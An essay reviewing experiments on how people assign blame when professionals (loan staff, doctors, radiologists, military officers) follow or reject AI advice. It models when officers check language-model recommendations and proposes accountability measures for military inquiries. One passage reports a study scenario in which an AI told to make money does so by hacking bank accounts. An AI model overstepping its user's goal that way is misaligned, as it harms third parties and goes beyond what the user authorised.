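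Participants assigned the employee between 7 and about 14 points more responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the employee's teammate was an AI rather than a human colleague. In one version, they judged someone else's team for putting wrong file numbers on applications. They gave the employee an average of 65.0 when the teammate was an AI and 53.8 when it was a colleague, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to decide, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in that study.

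The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and every scenario involved bank loans. In some versions, participants imagined themselves as the employee, which measures a person's own sense of responsibility instead of an observer's judgement. Still, the result suggests that observers who don't know who made a mistake may assume it was the human.

Clear evidence of fault seems to remove this difference. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, using scenarios from driving, medicine and military decision-making. A human and a machine each acted independently, and participants learned which had violated a norm. They blamed the violator more, and this effect was no different for humans than for machines. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. The machines did not advise the humans, so the studies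 do not directly test how people assign blame for advice.

People can also blame an AI more than its user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame. On a foreseeability scale, the AI averaged 67.9 and the user 38.1. In this case, the AI chose a harmful method to reach the user's harmless goal. A commander who approves a strike has also chosen the method, so the result gives little reason to expect that people would blame the AI more than the commander.

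The way researchers ask about blame also matters. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) asked university students to review automation failures as outsiders, such as auditors, might. Thomson works at the US Military Academy at West Point, but the participants were not described as soldiers. In two experiments, their responsibility ratings for the operator, the developer and the AI added up to more than 100 percent. Schoenherr and Thomson treat this as a sign that the students were not being wholly rational. Totals above 100 percent make sense in criminal law, though, because two people can each be fully guilty of the same crime.

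### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's dose

Medical research comes closer to the commander's situation, in which one professional receives advice and makes the decision. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed 1,356 answers after comprehension checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used an AI system to recommend drug doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient.

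Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating meant less liability. The treatment always caused harm, so the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it.

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. For the standard dose, the average rating was 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the doctor had overruled the AI to give it. For the unusual dose, the averages were 5.09 and 3.87. Agreeing with the AI therefore added the same amount in both cases:

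5.77 − 4.55 = 1.22 and 5.09 − 3.87 = 1.22

These gaps are fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by a further 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and kept to normal practice still got a lower rating than one who accepted it. If people judge officers the same way, following doctrine would not fully protect a commander who had overruled a model.

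Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Among Americans, agreement with the AI now added only 0.42 points for either dose. People may have become more used to AI mistakes, but the researchers also recruited participants differently and reworded the question, which may explain part of the decline.

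German laypeople gave even less weight to agreement with the AI, which added 0.30 points to their ratings for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one. They rated accepting and rejecting an unusual recommendation about equally.

The researchers also surveyed doctors because German courts often rely on doctors they appoint as experts. A court-martial's members likewise come from the same profession as the accused, so this group is probably the closest available comparison. On average, the doctors gave ratings 0.67 points higher than the American laypeople did. But they still gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to the doctor who rejected standard advice, compared with 6.03 for the one who accepted it. Only about 60 doctors read each version, so smaller differences between their averages could easily be due to chance.

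Both experiments used the same cancer case, without expert witnesses or a jury discussion. Neither included a version in which a human colleague gave the correct advice, so they cannot show whether people punish doctors specifically for overruling a machine. Leib and colleagues' results suggest that people might punish ignoring good advice from a person just as harshly.

### Radiologists who overrule a correct warning

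In a newer series of experiments, the doctor makes the same mistake in every version, which makes the comparison simpler. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, led by Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in two cases, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed chest abnormality.

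In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when the scenario did not mention AI. The share fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Overruling a correct AI therefore hurt the radiologist more than making the same mistake as the AI helped.

These judgements were milder among participants who learned the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

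Mock jurors seem to have taken the error rate as a reason why an honest professional might make a mistake. For a commander, knowing the rate could have the opposite effect in law, because it can count as notice of a risk. An inquiry should find out whether the commander knew the rate before the strike and what they did about it.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, tested whether changing the procedure would help. In the study's scenario, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that is dangerous for people with a brain bleed and suffered irreversible damage.

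In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. 74.7 percent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist read it twice. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the 22-point difference came from the procedure.

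Some of this leniency is reasonable, because a radiologist who looks twice has taken more care. A commander could similarly write a short assessment before opening the model's recommendation. But the study did not test whether the second reading has to be thorough to make jurors more lenient, so an officer who wrote a hurried note of "target looks valid" might be treated just as leniently.

Michael Bruno, a radiology professor on the research team, told Penn State Health News (2026) that legal risk is "a potential barrier" to developing the technology and improving care. Legal risk could also discourage doctors from overruling the AI when they have good reason to, because they cannot know beforehand whether the AI is right.

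### Results by decision and advice

The table covers the experiments that tested whether someone followed or rejected advice from an AI. For Leib and colleagues, "correct" advice means advice to be generous, which is a moral rather than a factual judgement. In the dose experiments, the first figure is for a standard recommendation and the second is for an unusual one.

| Experiment and measure | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
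|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leib and colleagues: punishment, 0–20 (higher is harsher) | 4.33 | 6.03 | 1.74 | 2.21 |
| Tobia and colleagues: reasonableness, 1–7 (lower is harsher) | 5.77; 5.09 | 3.87; 4.55 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, Americans: same scale | 5.45; 5.16 | 4.74; 5.03 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, German laypeople: same scale | 5.24; 4.80 | 4.73; 4.94 | Not tested | Not tested |
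| Tacconelli and colleagues, German doctors: same scale | 6.03; 6.07 | 5.31; 5.79 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Radiology trial, 2025: share siding with the patient | 50% | Nearly 75% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Double-reading trial: share siding with the patient | Not tested | 74.7% after one reading; 52.9% after two | Not tested | Not tested |

People judged rejecting correct advice more harshly in every comparison except the German laypeople's rating of unusual recommendations, where the small difference was in the opposite direction.

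The medical experiments examined only decisions that ended in harm. Leib and colleagues included decisions that did not. Surprisingly, evaluators spent about 0.3 points more on punishing people who had rejected selfish advice and behaved generously than on punishing people who had behaved generously without any advice (1.92 points). The difference is small, but it suggests that rejecting advice can increase a person's punishment even when the advice is bad.

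### Experiments about military strikes

None of the experiments in the table involved a military decision. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. They varied the machine's autonomy and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. A drone operator's job differs from that of a commander who reads a recommendation, and the operator may have much less time.

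*Is Morality a Convenience?*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, used a survey experiment to study how a sense of threat affects Americans' views on moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare. The question also matters for inquiries, because a strike may look more excusable to people who still feel under attack than to people who judge it years later.

No publicly known experiment has asked serving officers or military judges to assign blame for a strike that followed an AI system's advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment that surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, but it measured what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

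There is also little research on blame and language models. Leib and colleagues used real advice from GPT-4, but the evaluators saw only which option it favoured. The medical experiments involved specialised tools that recommended a dose or read a scan, and did not test how observers react to a fluent summary that leaves out a date, or to a commander who never learned that a model had written the estimate.

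### Blame for a machine that cannot be at fault

Some people blame AI systems for harm, even though courts cannot convict software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to that blame when the law does not allow it. Their 199 American participants each judged two of four incidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI. About 36 percent gave the AI a share.

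The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where they had blamed the AI. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how the shift is calculated. A company can compensate a victim, so it matters whether the AI's share goes to the company or makes the victim look more at fault.

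The participants were judging civil claims over accidents, not the conduct of soldiers. But the same process could affect a disciplinary board that hears that the model misled everyone but has only officers before it. Its members could shift blame from the software to the captain who forwarded the draft, especially if the supplier's engineers never testify.

In a later stage, participants learned how their percentages would affect the compensation. They rarely changed their answers enough to alter who would pay. Those who did gave new arguments or assumptions about the facts and did not mention the legal rule or the money. The reasons people give for a verdict may therefore leave out what changed their minds.

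### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different situations, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether people blame humans or machines more. The AI gave advice in Leib and colleagues' experiment, shared the work in the bank studies, and chose the crime in the hacking scenario. It tended to receive more blame the more freely it acted. But results can conflict even when the scenarios are similar. Nguyen and colleagues cite one driving experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers erred, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more across the situations tested.

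Blame also depends on what people know about the mistake. When Nyilasy and colleagues left it unclear who had made the mistake, participants leaned towards blaming the human. Participants in Meier and colleagues' study could tell who was at fault and assigned blame accordingly. In the radiology trials, everyone knew who had missed the bleed, but a correct AI result made the mistake look easier to avoid.

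The studies also made different comparisons. Leib and colleagues compared an AI adviser with a human one and found almost no difference, while the medical experiments compared correct AI advice with incorrect AI advice and found a large difference. Both findings can be true, because observers may care much more about whether advice was good than about where it came from.

### What investigators and court members should guard against

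The main danger is that investigators will judge the advice in hindsight. If a commander dismissed a warning about families in Warehouse 6 and families died, the warning looks obviously right afterwards. Investigators should judge the commander by how the warning looked at the time. A commander who did not check it may still deserve punishment, but for ignoring a risk, not simply for disagreeing with a system that turned out to be right.

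An administrative inquiry could test for hindsight bias by giving two reviewers a file that ends at the moment of approval. They would judge the commander's checks before learning what the missile hit or whether the model was right. If they find the decision reasonable and colleagues who know the outcome do not, the inquiry should work out which fact caused the disagreement. A court-martial is less able to withhold the outcome, because the prosecutor may have to prove that someone died.

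Board members can also judge a commander too favorably for agreeing with the model. A commander who approved a false recommendation within a minute may look better than one who spent an hour on a correct warning and then overruled it. Board members can correct for this by asking what the commander would have done if an unfamiliar analyst had said the same thing. They should also give little weight to a written first assessment unless it cites evidence and the audit log shows that the commander made it before seeing the recommendation.

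Investigators should examine each person's duty, knowledge and choices separately, and should not ask a board to divide 100 percent of the blame. When the total is fixed, excusing one officer makes another look more guilty, and the software's share has to be reassigned to someone. If the evidence does not show who introduced an error, the report should leave that question open instead of assuming it was the person who worked with the model.

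A military judge could tell the members of a court-martial how often the system makes the kind of mistake at issue, as long as both sides can question the figure. The judge should also explain that a high error rate does not automatically excuse the accused.

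## Whether shared blame makes people accept advice too easily

An officer who expects a board to put some of the blame on the software has less to lose by trusting it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe a common worry about this: the more easily soldiers can blame their technological aides, the less care they will take to prevent mistakes. The argument is a chain of three claims:

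1. Advice from a machine makes an officer feel less responsible for a decision, or expect less punishment if it goes wrong.
2. The officer therefore checks the advice less.
3. With less checking, the officer accepts more wrong advice.

How responsible officers feel for a strike can differ from how much punishment they expect. For example, an officer may feel guilty about a strike that no board would punish. Psychologists call it moral buffering when sharing a decision with a machine protects a person from guilt. *Rethinking personhood and agency* similarly warns that people who see the AI as the real decider may feel free to follow it without scrutiny.

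Acceptance alone is poor evidence that shared blame makes people accept advice too easily. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People can do either for reasons unrelated to blame. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists avoiding responsibility as one possible cause of over-reliance, alongside excessive trust and user error. People can also follow a machine's advice and still feel fully responsible. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants who had seen an AI's reasoning on a moral question described it as a guide but said the decision remained their own.

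### Does advice make people feel less responsible?

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each one, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own moral responsibility.

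People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so people with one action had not simply shifted responsibility to the developer.

A commander who compares three ranked courses of action probably resembles the participants who still had a choice. A duty officer who sees one target and an "approve" button is closer to those who had none. That officer can formally refuse, but every participant could also reject all the actions, and they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

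The experiment tests the claim about responsibility but provides little evidence about whether people check advice. People given only one action decided faster, but they had no alternatives to compare. They also made the best decisions, because until the final emergency the action the AI left them was always correct.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes a military experiment that found a broader drop in felt responsibility. Cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their choices in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI. Their scores on an indirect measure of agency, the sense of controlling one's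 own actions, rose in the difficult cases.

These results are the strongest evidence from a military sample for the start of the chain, though the two measures suggest different conclusions. Officers also felt less responsible with the conservative AI, so feeling less responsible does not necessarily make an officer more willing to attack. The results also do not prove that the change in responsibility caused the change in choices.

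### Do people use a machine to share blame?

Some people may seek out a machine because it lets them share the blame. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give another person and could involve an AI system. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it, and those who involved it gave significantly less. The result is a correlation, so participants may have held the AI responsible to excuse a choice they had already made. They also knew that giving less was selfish, whereas an officer who trusts a faulty summary does not know it is faulty.

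*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reports that people's trust in AI teammates ran against the chain of command, with lower-ranked, human-like teammates trusted more and blamed less. In the study, 31 adults guided aircraft past a danger zone in a computer game, with recommendations from AI teammates. Each teammate looked either human or mechanical and wore one, two or three stars, while the participant held two-star rank. All the teammates had the same error rates.

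Among the human-like teammates, participants blamed the one-star version 0.62 points less than the three-star version on a seven-point scale. The odds that they would accept a recommendation were about 1.5 times as high for the one-star version as for the three-star version. If people accept advice more readily when they can blame the adviser, participants should have accepted more from the three-star version.

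This is weak evidence against the chain, because participants did not see the three-star teammates as leaders any more than they did the others, so the ranks may not have worked as intended. Participants also rated blame after each mission, so the ratings do not measure how much blame they expected to share beforehand.

### How often trainee officers follow wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. After the cadet's first answer, an adviser usually suggested an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to a 2022 survey in nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university.

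In the easier trials, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those figures appear to include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice:

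236 cadets × 5 trials × 0.44 ≈ 519

If the analysis did include all of them, many participants kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

The experiment measures whether participants accepted wrong advice, but not how responsible they felt. The cadets may have done better because of military training, AI education or a stronger sense of duty, and the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

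In an experiment funded by the Australian Army, Dobos and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers clips of a person approaching or passing friendly troops with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those an image-recognition system produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of a label nor its accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly.

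The full report gives more detail. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, explain that the first 54 participants saw clear footage, so the team blurred it for the other 27 in case clear vision had made the labels unnecessary. In the clips with a rifle or camera, the shares of correct decisions were:

| Footage | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
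|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had warned participants that labels might be wrong, and many stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Participants could also look at the object themselves, while a commander reading a summary of twelve reports would have to open the sources to check it. The experiment did not measure whether people use AI to spread moral responsibility, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest raising the stakes in future experiments to find out.

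Knowing an adviser for a long time might matter more than a label on a screen. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports on 62 US cadets who worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then considered a wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, even if more civilians died, and 30 cadets (48 percent) changed their answer. The robot assistant persuaded 20 of 41 cadets and the human assistant 10 of 21, almost the same share. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

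These cadets were easily persuaded, but the dilemma contained no factual error that a check could have caught. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. It also did not measure how responsible the cadets felt. The closest evidence is in their written explanations. Cadets wrote that they were simply following the assistant in no more than 8 percent of these explanations at either stage.

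### Does accountability make people check?

None of these experiments recorded whether people looked at the evidence before accepting advice. The best evidence on that question comes from older aviation research. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported two flight-simulator experiments, one with students and one with airline pilots, in which automated aids sometimes failed. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

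The pilots who felt more accountable checked more, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no clear effect. Careful pilots may tend to feel more accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick provided stronger evidence in 2000 by making only some of their student participants accountable. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the automation.

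The students' results suggest that accountability can improve checking, which supports the middle step of the chain and may offer a remedy. But no lives were at risk in the simulator, and checking a gauge is simpler than comparing fluent text with thirty reports, as an officer would have to do.

### A model of the decision to check

A simple model shows how shared blame could reduce checking even if the officer is entirely rational. It assumes that the officer cares only about personal penalties and the effort of checking, and checks when

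error chance × detection chance × share of blame × penalty > cost of checking

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the advice has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and a check catches 80 percent of errors. The penalty for a wrongful strike is 100 units, and the time and effort of a check amount to 2.5 units.

- With all the blame: 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 × 100 = 4, so the officer checks.
- With half the blame: 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 2, so the officer does not.

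The officer stops checking the language model's recommendations once the officer's expected share of blame falls below 62.5 percent. The people under the missile face the same danger however blame is shared, but this model of the officer's decision includes only what the officer could lose.

A check can also raise a false alarm and lead an officer to override correct advice. Mock jurors tended to judge doctors more harshly for that than for following wrong advice. Suppose that checks cast doubt on 2 percent of correct recommendations, and that overriding one brings a penalty of 150. The officer bears this penalty alone, because the software advised the opposite. The expected cost is

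0.95 × 0.02 × 150 = 2.85

Even if the officer bears all the blame, checking is now worth only 4 − 2.85 = 1.15, which is less than the 2.5 needed to justify it. If the officer bears half the blame, checking is worth 2 − 2.85 = −0.85, so the officer would avoid it even if it took no effort.

If a superior orders the check anyway and it raises an alarm, the chance that the advice is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.68

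An officer who expects half the blame would still do better by following the recommendation. The expected penalty is 0.68 × 50 = 34 for following it and 0.32 × 150 = 48 for overriding it. In this example, shared blame and a heavy penalty for overriding make it safer for the officer to approve a strike that is probably a mistake.

### Workload and justified trust

Officers may skip checks for reasons unrelated to blame. In the model, a heavier workload makes checking more burdensome, and officers who trust a good system assume it is less likely to err.

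| Change to the first example | Expected penalty avoided | Cost of checking | Does the officer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the officer bears all the blame | 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The officer expects half the blame | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| Other urgent work doubles the cost | 4 | 5 | No |
| The system is wrong only 2 percent of the time | 1.6 | 2.5 | No |

An audit log would look the same in the last three rows, with an approval and no opened sources. Reports that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven also do not establish whether they expected to share the blame, lacked time or believed the system was accurate.

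Some evidence supports trust as an explanation. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, as long as the tests covered the task at hand.

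The remedy depends on why the officer accepts advice too easily. An overloaded officer needs more time, or software that shows each source's date beside the claim. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations of why the AI might be wrong as a remedy for excessive trust. Showing them when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent, without changing who was accountable. Showing them all the time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

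Interviews could help separate the causes. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes questions for members of military teams that work with AI, including when exactly they stopped feeling responsible and what affected that feeling. Answers given after a wrongful strike would need to be interpreted carefully, because an officer may have a reason to say that the machine took over.

Researchers could test whether shared blame makes officers accept advice too easily by giving them summaries with planted errors. They could tell half the officers that a board would hold them solely accountable, and the other half that the supplier would share the blame. Software could record which sources each officer opened. If the officers who expected to share the blame felt less responsible, opened fewer sources and approved more of the errors, the evidence for this effect would be much stronger than it is now.

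### Would stricter personal liability help?

In the model, doubling the penalty to 200 cancels the effect of halving the blame. This is the simplest argument for strict personal liability, under which an officer would be fully responsible for any wrongful strike, however much the software contributed.

The main objection is that officers who fear punishment make defensive decisions. Doctors who fear lawsuits order tests that do little for the patient, and officers could similarly collect signatures, repeat checks or refuse sound targets. In the first example, a penalty of 1,000 makes a check worth up to 40 units to the officer, even if the delay leaves soldiers under fire. If strict liability also covers harm from overriding correct advice, agreeing with the machine may still look safest.

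Punishing bad outcomes may also teach officers the wrong lesson. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who commanded aircraft in a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision each minute for up to seven minutes. They changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but often misjudged which decisions had caused the failure and blamed the wrong adviser. An officer punished a year after a strike may find it even harder to work out what to do differently.

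It is therefore better to hold officers accountable for the check than for the outcome. Suppose inspectors examine a random 10 percent of approvals, including those that ended well, and an officer who skipped a required check loses 10 units. This adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected penalty that an officer avoids by checking. For the officer with half the blame in the first example, that penalty rises from 2 to 3, which is enough to make checking worthwhile. The officer cannot share the added penalty with the software, because the duty to check belongs to a person.

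Inspectors would have to distinguish officers who checked a recommendation from those who just clicked to approve it. They could ask the officer to state, before approving, how old the key source is and what evidence would show that the target is civilian. Research on accountability supports this. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided to an informed audience whose opinion they don't know. People who know the audience's opinion tend to say what it wants to hear.

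Officers who know their commander likes the model will probably write justifications for agreeing with it, so someone outside that commander's staff should read them. A headquarters also makes accepting the advice easier than rejecting it if only rejections require a written reason. To avoid this, it could require written reasons for a random sample of acceptances and tell officers, before they decide, whether accepting the advice would require one.
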